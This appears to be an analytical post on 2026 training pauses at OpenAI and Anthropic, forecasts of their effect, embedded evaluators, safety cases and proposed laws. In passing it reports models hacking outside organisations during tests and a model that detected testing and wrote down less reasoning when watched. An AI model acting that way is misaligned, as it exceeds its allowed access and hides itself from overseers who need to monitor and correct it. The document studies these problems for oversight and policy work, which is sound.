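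On 18 November OpenAI said it was pacing its models, and pointed to pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had resumed training on 1 October, so it was presumably referring to the earlier pauses rather than announcing another.

In OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman, Brockman and the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI wants the whole industry to share these standards so that more cautious companies don't lose ground to rivals. Altman had also called for shared standards in August, on the day OpenAI disclosed its two-week stop, but he added that the company "will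 act unilaterally in the meantime".

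## Anthropic's slowdowns in 2026

Anthropic also held back work in the second half of 2026. In the summer it was responding to break-ins by its own models, much as OpenAI was. In the autumn it postponed its next pretraining run and said that no incident had prompted the decision. This is probably the closest either company has come to the unforced pause that critics ask for. But the delay was short, and one group of forecasters estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

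### After the summer's break-ins

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic halted external tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 30 July it disclosed a similar problem. Staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

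Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated workspaces where a model attempts tasks during training. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said the pause had lasted several weeks and some environments were still off.

Halting a test leaves the lab knowing less about what the model can do, without slowing the model's development. Closing an RL environment slows development because the model can't train on the tasks in it, but Anthropic could go on training in safer environments. OpenAI went further that summer by stopping RL training of its latest models meant for release.

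Like much of OpenAI's summer slowdown, these stops were largely responses to incidents, though Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its old test runs. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, KTVU reported.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his second pacing essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Lotz reported that it was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern of one. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety and security work hasn't gone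 far enough by January, a judgment the company alone makes.

Anthropic has a specific plan for the delay. It had already moved dozens of people from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also set up restricted computing clusters that make model weights harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, replaced some outside software with its own and reviewed its training data. The transfers amount to roughly 3% of its staff, but presumably a larger share of the teams that build models.

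Much of this work is more useful before a training run than after it. Security improvements made beforehand are in place before there are any weights to steal, and a review of the training data can catch problems before the model learns from them. Better preparation could reduce the risk even if the model arrived on its original date, so the delay's value doesn't depend only on how much it slows AI down.

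Anthropic is also holding back finished models. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models and quoted Amodei on the "costly delays" from launching models later, both inside the company and to customers. Business Today reported that the hold covers some frontier models and lasts until Anthropic has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Business Today's narrower description is probably more accurate, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

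In September, the blogger thezvi had asked for more than this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wanted Anthropic to match OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by releasing no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He thought Anthropic was in a position to wait because Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead. The November releases came seven weeks before the date he had proposed.

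#### An older decision than it seemed

Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus before announcing it to the public. The newsletter Tech Trenches found it among the risk factors in the version filed on 26 October, where Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights. Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic had presented the same fact to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership.

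The filing makes the delay itself more believable, though the complaint about publicity is fair. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The date also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before METR published its estimate of how much the company's research was accelerating, and before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Neither announcement can have forced the decision, although Anthropic already had the figures behind both.

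### How six weeks can shrink to days

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used their model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They think this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because pretraining is only one source of progress. According to a LessWrong post about large cuts in computing power, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, the AI Futures model uses the same formula as Cotra's calculation. The formula multiplies training compute, which is all the computing power the lab has spent on training so far, by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. Postponing a pretraining run holds back training compute but has little effect on the gain from algorithms, because researchers keep running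 smaller experiments and finding better methods. Amodei concedes part of this in a note to his essay, saying that continuing research will offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

If C grows fourfold a year and M tenfold, and a lab adds nothing to C for six weeks, E ends the six weeks only about 16 days behind where it would otherwise have been, because M keeps growing. If the lab then trains at the rate it had always planned, the gap narrows, because C is a running total and the missing six weeks become a smaller and smaller part of it. E is about four days behind a year after the delay began, and about two days behind after eighteen months. The tenfold figure is the LessWrong post's rough guess at the current pace of software progress and the fourfold one is invented, so this example illustrates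 the mechanism but doesn't reconstruct Lifland's estimate.

#### What the model assumes

The formula applies each new algorithm to all the computing power the lab has ever spent, as if a method discovered this month could improve a model trained years ago. In practice, a lab has to spend fresh computing power to benefit from a new method. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* argues that the formula therefore understates how much a lab slows down when it freezes or sharply cuts its training. The error is serious for a 90% cut but probably modest for a six-week slowdown, which would fit the forecasters' remark that their figure is a little low.

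The post's revised model still treats AI progress as one continuous training run, but labs sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, for instance to change its basic design. If Anthropic's next pretraining run would have brought abilities that no amount of RL could add to its existing models, postponing it sets the company back further than the post's model estimates.

The delay could be even smaller, because my round numbers assume that idle chips contribute nothing, whereas Anthropic could use them for experiments or further RL. The staff transfers would increase the delay, since people who leave the RL and pretraining teams stop improving algorithms. This effect would be small in the AI Futures model, where computing power for experiments, rather than researchers, is the main limit on progress during the period when AI takes over AI research.

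### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new measure may slow the company more. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, says Anthropic may lengthen it, and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Lifland welcomed the wait as a form of pacing his group had already written about, and also saw value in a lab simply practising the technique.

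The wait slows a loop in which each model helps build the next. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.2. A lab that uses the old model for two extra weeks loses a little over a day of progress. The loss is tiny, but it recurs with every new model and grows if each model improves on the last by a wider margin. A pretraining delay, by contrast, happens once, and the lab gradually makes up most of it.

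*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a much stronger measure, capping the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean also write for the AI Futures Project, so all the estimates below come from one group.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run moved by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
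| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

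The cap does so much more because it cuts the experiments that Anthropic's delay leaves alone.

The figures for the 14-day wait are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the lab maintains the wait for the whole period in which AI takes over its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait covers every small improvement to a model. Labs improve their models continually through RL, so if Anthropic counted only major new models as advancing the frontier, its researchers could use most improvements immediately.

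Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objected that the essay doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Even in good faith, safety work is hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. An embedded evaluator could look at the doubtful cases if Anthropic gave them the records.

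### Whether six weeks is a large sacrifice

Amodei argues that the delay is not trivial because American labs are very close together. If a lab's nearest rival is three months behind, delaying a new generation of models by six weeks loses nearly half of the lab's lead in that generation.

Amodei is measuring Anthropic's place in the race, and Lifland is measuring how much later AI becomes dangerous. Both could be right, but their claims are in tension. If continuing research makes up for nearly all the missing pretraining, Anthropic has also given up only a few days of capability relative to its rivals. Amodei can call the delay a large sacrifice only if he believes a new base model matters much more than it does in the AI Futures model. He may have good reason to, since he knows what Anthropic expects from its next run and customers do pay for new models. But if he is right, the pause would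 also delay dangerous AI by more than Lifland thinks.

#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier, so the price probably reflected it already. The index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces index funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, let alone that investors rewarded it. Tech Trenches, which considers the announcement self-serving, admitted that it couldn't tell how much of the morning's rise of about 7% came from the essay.

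Anthropic's share price was already volatile. In its eleven days on the market, the company's value had fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. Investors may also have liked the rules proposed in the rest of the essay, which a rich company could afford more easily than a newcomer. A share price can also rise on a day when a company gives something up, if other news outweighs the loss.

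#### Costlier delays

Anthropic's delay of Mythos by about four months is better evidence of sacrifice than the November delay. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quoted him.

An earlier decision may have cost Anthropic even more. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and Amodei chose to continue safety testing rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid setting off a race, but one began anyway. He later said he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

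In both cases Anthropic only held back a release, but it probably lost more each time than it will from the November delay. These decisions are good evidence that Amodei will give up money and fame when he thinks a release is dangerous. But the 2022 decision is weaker evidence about the present company, because Anthropic then had roughly 50 employees and no public shareholders.

### The argument about how much time is needed

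The AI Futures Project called the November measures a step in the right direction. Its main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads his essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to achieve this. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI more capable than people. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the extra time probably has to come from an international agreement.

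A six-week delay hardly matters on Lifland's view, except as practice, but a few weeks of security and alignment work before each run could matter a great deal on Amodei's. thezvi describes Amodei as believing that excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says that Amodei asserts the rest rather than arguing for it. I think this is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. The 18,000 security problems and the summer's break-ins show that there was plenty for careful operations to fix, but not that a much more capable model would be safe once all of it was fixed.

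Stopping only until the safety work looks good enough also has a problem. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares the general approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as quickly as the driver expects. He adds that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so companies under pressure will tend to accept a poor one. He was criticising a system with outside auditors, which Anthropic's delay lacks.

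#### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause in AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

The answer would make it much easier to predict when Anthropic might stop. If Amodei would support such a pause, competition is keeping the company from stopping, and an agreement with its rivals and China could lead it to pause. If he would still oppose such a pause, an agreement wouldn't be enough, and a pause would depend on his losing confidence that AI can be built safely, the one case in which he has promised to stop.

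The first reason may also be weaker than Amodei suggests. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects that limits on American labs' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might even widen the real gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in August in *How to pace the US frontier*, adding that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal. If they are right, fear of China is a poor reason to rule out a moderate slowdown, even one by every American lab, though it could still be a reason to oppose a halt of many years.

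### Early December

By 4 December there seem to have been no reports that Anthropic had extended the delay or begun the run early. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a lab with a good product can postpone its next pretraining run for a few weeks without losing many customers.

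## What would show in advance that a lab would pause

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and most of them followed a break-in. Predicting whether a lab would stop for months, before an accident and while its rivals carried on, requires evidence that a lab unwilling to pause wouldn't also produce. A promise isn't enough, because a lab gives up nothing on the day it makes one, and the promise helps its recruitment, publicity and relations with politicians whether or not the lab means it.

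Public warnings about AI have the same weakness. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that much of the industry's concern is sincere, but also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese. A lab might therefore ask for strict rules out of fear, self-interest or both.

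Outsiders can learn a little more from remarks that count against the speaker. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which thezvi reprinted, includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A lab preparing its staff and investors for a long unilateral pause would have little reason to say that.

### A test for evidence

Call a lab willing if it would stop training for six months, alone, before any accident, and unwilling if it wouldn't. Evidence is useful to the extent that willing labs are more likely to produce it:

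> Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if willing) / P(evidence if unwilling)

A ratio of 1 tells an observer nothing. Otherwise, the observer multiplies the odds that the lab is willing by the ratio.

The numbers in these examples are invented. An observer starts with a 20% chance that a lab is willing to pause, which is odds of 0.25. The lab then stops training for two weeks after a public incident. Perhaps 90% of willing labs would do that, but so would 70% of unwilling ones, because any company has to repair its systems. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the odds to about 0.32 and the observer's estimate to only 24%.

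Suppose the lab instead gives an outside body a binding veto over its training runs. Even a lab willing to pause might hesitate to do this, so we assume a 30% chance that it would, and a 3% chance for an unwilling lab. A willing lab is then 10 times as likely to grant the veto, so the estimated probability that this lab is willing to pause rises from 20% to 71%.

The lack of a veto is much weaker evidence. On the same numbers, 70% of willing labs and 97% of unwilling ones wouldn't grant one, so the observer's estimate of the chance that the lab is willing to pause falls only from 20% to 15%. Keeping control of its own training is therefore not enough to show that a lab is unwilling.

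Short stops that share a cause are also weaker evidence than independent ones. Three independent stops would give a ratio of about 2. If all three followed from one break-in, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, because whatever led an unwilling lab to make the first stop would probably lead it to make the others.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments have the same problem when they threaten war, because a government can issue a threat it doesn't intend to carry out. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands, so that they face consequences if they back down, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model,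 leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

Anthropic lost part of its lead when it held back its Mythos model. That is good evidence of what its leaders valued at the time, but it left them free to choose differently next time. A commitment that would be damaging to break gives a lab a reason to stop even after its leaders have changed their minds or left. Such commitments are therefore a better guide than past sacrifices to whether a lab would pause years from now. They are also riskier for the lab, because they could lead to a long, expensive pause that does no good. Anthropic made this complaint about its own 2023 pledge.

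Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They added instalment costs, which the sender keeps incurring for as long as the commitment lasts, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start but can partly recover later. Permanent access for outside evaluators is an instalment cost. A highly secure computing cluster is closer to a reducible cost, since the lab can also use it to train and sell its next model.

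One of the paper's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared and took part in dismissing Altman a month later, so the paper's comparison of the two companies deserves some caution. Its framework doesn't depend on that comparison.

### What a lab could do by itself

A precise trigger with no exception clause makes it clear when a lab has broken its word, but a lab unwilling to pause can write one and delete it later. Which document contains the rule matters more. California requires a lab to follow its published framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate one to comply. Calvin complained that Anthropic's version has no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi took it as proof that the company would make one submission for the law and another "for real". A lab would send a stronger signal by moving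 its stopping rule into the document a state can enforce than by only making the wording more precise. It could also promise six months' public notice before loosening the rule, so that it couldn't drop the rule in the week it applied.

Penalties for breaking its commitments would give a lab a direct reason to keep them, but the existing penalties are tiny. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic has $500 billion in compute deals, according to Calvin's list. A lab could create a serious penalty itself, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit 5% of a year's revenue if an independent arbiter found that it had trained past its own limit. Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi, but this is little evidence that it would pause, because it gave up the stock whether or not it ever does.

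Its compute deals may leave a lab unable to afford a long pause. If Anthropic's $500 billion were spread evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), it would owe nearly $1 billion a week, or about $25 billion during a six-month pause. It could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers. A lab that wanted to keep a long pause possible would hold cash for one or pay its suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries. A lab unwilling to pause might want the same flexibility in case demand fell, so these preparations are only moderate evidence that a lab would pause. But a lab with neither reserves nor flexible contracts might be unable to stop for long even if it wanted to.

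A lab's conditions for restarting a paused run are informative if the lab publishes them beforehand and could fail them. OpenAI's August condition for restarting its largest RL run was more evidence of alignment, which almost any good result would satisfy. A stricter condition would name the test, the passing score and the grader. A lab unwilling to pause would avoid such a condition, because a bad score could keep its training run paused for months.

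Rehearsals would test whether a lab is able to pause. A lab could stop a real training run without warning its staff, time how long that took, and publish the result. A lab unwilling to pause for safety could easily do the same, so a rehearsal would be little evidence of willingness, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is still worth doing because a willing lab also needs to be able to stop, and OpenAI's slow response to its September alert showed that stopping can go wrong.

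Stopping before any incident is better evidence, and Anthropic's pretraining delay is an example. But a lab unwilling to pause for safety might also accept a six-week delay to gain goodwill if it had new shareholders and an interest in forthcoming legislation. A six-month delay would be much harder to explain that way.

The strongest advance evidence that a lab would pause is probably an outside body with the power to stop its work. No frontier lab is known to have given an outside body a veto over training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let in outsiders who could confirm that work had stopped, which is a smaller concession than a veto and weaker evidence that a lab would pause.

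### Embedded evaluators

In a September essay, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day.

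Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, the two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture does have such business, and would risk losing it along with the evaluation contract if it published a damaging report.

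Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic decided what METR would see for that review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

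CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a smaller pilot that OpenAI ran in the summer. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, which it calls a first phase, go further but still set narrow limits.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | The system that monitors agents | One researcher from each, accompanied on site | A broad summary; they couldn't disclose what OpenAI redacted |
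| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval; METR may describe and dispute the limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
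| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and results | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run for misbehaviour, though it had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

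In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack and can talk only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and getting no good answer. thezvi still welcomed the projects, since no one had forced OpenAI to accept them, and called the partners credible.

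Labs have a legitimate reason for some limits on what evaluators can disclose. They worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and an evaluator who works inside two competing labs knows a great deal about both. But a lab can protect a model's design and still let an evaluator report that the lab broke a safety rule. Anthropic's terms with METR come closer to making that distinction.

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement have mostly said it is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects reading internal reports to use up most of METR's capacity.

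Six people could still answer a narrow question, such as whether a pretraining run started in November or January, or whether researchers used a new model during its 14-day waiting period. Outsiders lacked these facts about every pause in 2026. A lab could obstruct such a check by keeping a project outside what the evaluators are allowed to examine, supplying records late, or letting the arrangement lapse after an unwelcome report. A long fixed term would help, as would giving the evaluators the right to say publicly what the lab refused to show them.

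Letting evaluators in is weak evidence that a lab would pause, because they only observe, and an unwilling lab could admit them while it had nothing to hide. The evidence is stronger if evaluators can publish without the lab's permission, because the lab then can't break a promise quietly. By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better evidence than anything OpenAI agreed to in November, though much weaker than a veto.

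### Safety cases before training continues

In September, OpenAI described how it might argue that the next step is safe (a safety case) before training a new model. thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

In November, OpenAI said that such an argument relies on different safeguards at different stages. During training, the company can't yet count on the model to behave well, so the argument depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff or customers use the model, its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

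Apollo's project shows what a lab has to establish. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last three claims could fail together, so they support one another less than they appear to. A model that recognised tests and kept its plans out of its written reasoning could pass the tests and leave no visible attempts. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. According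 to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If so, the fourth claim may hold for now on those tasks, where it matters most.

Westover argues against relying on safety cases even if outside auditors can halt development. Besides warning about braking too late, he points out that a safety case for one model doesn't cover other dangers from the same lab. For example, a thief could steal a better training method even if the lab never built a dangerous model with it. He also fears that weak safety cases would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

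Lifland and other colleagues of Westover's had been more hopeful in August. They thought the ideal regime would probably be a legal limit on each company's risk, as estimated by several outside assessors. Unlike a flat limit on research, it would slow labs most when the danger was greatest and reward specific precautions, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. But they warned that it would need a lot of preparation and competent assessors. Westover's objection is to using the method now, so the two positions are compatible.

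Their illustrative limit was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran at that limit for a year, the combined chance would be about 30%. They compare this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A lab could therefore meet an official standard and still take an enormous risk.

A safety case is easy to imitate when the lab assesses its own models. It is better evidence that the lab would pause if the lab has failed some of those models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and much better evidence if an outsider can reject the case. The lab could still weaken the process by choosing a friendly assessor or leaving out unfavourable records. Assessors could guard against this by setting the criteria for passing in advance and inspecting the original records. thezvi reported that Google,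 OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body could write the criteria, although the three labs would be setting the standard for themselves.

### Joint limits

Most lab leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did, and several proposals rely on that willingness. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work. The labs then study the capability and add safeguards, and each resumes only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

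Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between labs, a single auditor who tests every participant's models, and a legal duty to pause. An agreement between labs raises the antitrust problem, which a legal duty would largely avoid.

If a lab joined such a scheme, outsiders would learn little about whether it would stop alone, because the scheme removes most of the disadvantage of stopping first. The scheme could still make a pause much more likely. Its weak point is the tests, since a failure halts everyone's work and so gives every participant a reason to prefer easy tests. A shared auditor with its own tests would reduce this problem.

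#### A common measure of capability

OpenAI wants to base its proposed capability thresholds, which labs could pass only with adequate safeguards, partly on perplexity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

> Perplexity = 1 / p

Perplexity is 1/p, where p is the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p rises from one in eight to one in seven, perplexity falls from 8 to 7. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

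Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore build a much more capable model through reinforcement learning while its perplexity stayed the same. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. An outside body could make scores easier to compare by having every lab's model predict the same unpublished text, but it would still need other tests to measure the gains from reasoning.

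#### Caps on research compute

To enforce their cap on capability research, Larsen and Dean would have each company log the purpose and chip-hours of every job. An independent auditor would verify the totals, and the company would publish them. In one of their examples, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The think tank IFP has suggested a conditional version, which would move resources into applications or safety work only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold.

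Such disclosures would also let outsiders check a pause directly. If a lab said it had stopped its research but the share of compute going to capabilities didn't fall, outsiders would have reason to question the claim.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that arms control worked for missiles because satellites could count them, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering users' questions. That is a strong argument against monitoring from a distance, but a weaker one against auditors who can read the company's records, so these proposals depend on the kind of access that evaluators are now negotiating.

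A lab could evade a cap by leaving work out of its records or describing capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra checks would limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a lab under a 15% cap might be using 21%, far less than the 64% in their example.

Classifying research as safety or capability work is a harder problem to fix than counting the compute it uses. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by making labs publish the code and results from a protected share of their compute, with limited exceptions. A lab could still use that share for capability research, but it would be paying for discoveries that its rivals could use for free.

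### Laws that could block training

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and three of his suggestions could force labs to stop or wait. The first is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The second would let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases, internal use and frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would bar labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Like OpenAI's proposal, the third would need an agreed measure of capability.

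An auditor could verify the waiting period by comparing the date a lab finished a model with the date of the first research job that used it. It would be harder to decide which improvements are significant and which jobs count as capability research. In August, Lifland's group suggested a simpler rule that would let labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then usually get a new model before the lab's researchers could use it to build the next one.

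Blocking a training run requires more judgement. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but would still rather give the government this power than let companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A company could try to hide a run by describing it as a routine update. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators and a risk assessment at the start of each frontier run, which would make that harder. The government could also abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues consider this risk greater with judgements about safety than with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone.

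Anthropic had asked for much less in a draft bill it circulated in the autumn. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and only a federal judge in Washington could grant it. An evaluator may see that a training run is going badly long before anyone could call the danger imminent.

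Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted to let a court block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He said the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to put into legal language. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such terms even as a starting point. The draft is probably better evidence than the November essay of what Anthropic would accept in law, because the company wrote the draft for congressional offices that might use the text. The essay may still reflect a real change of mind.

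Congress has other proposals before it. The House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

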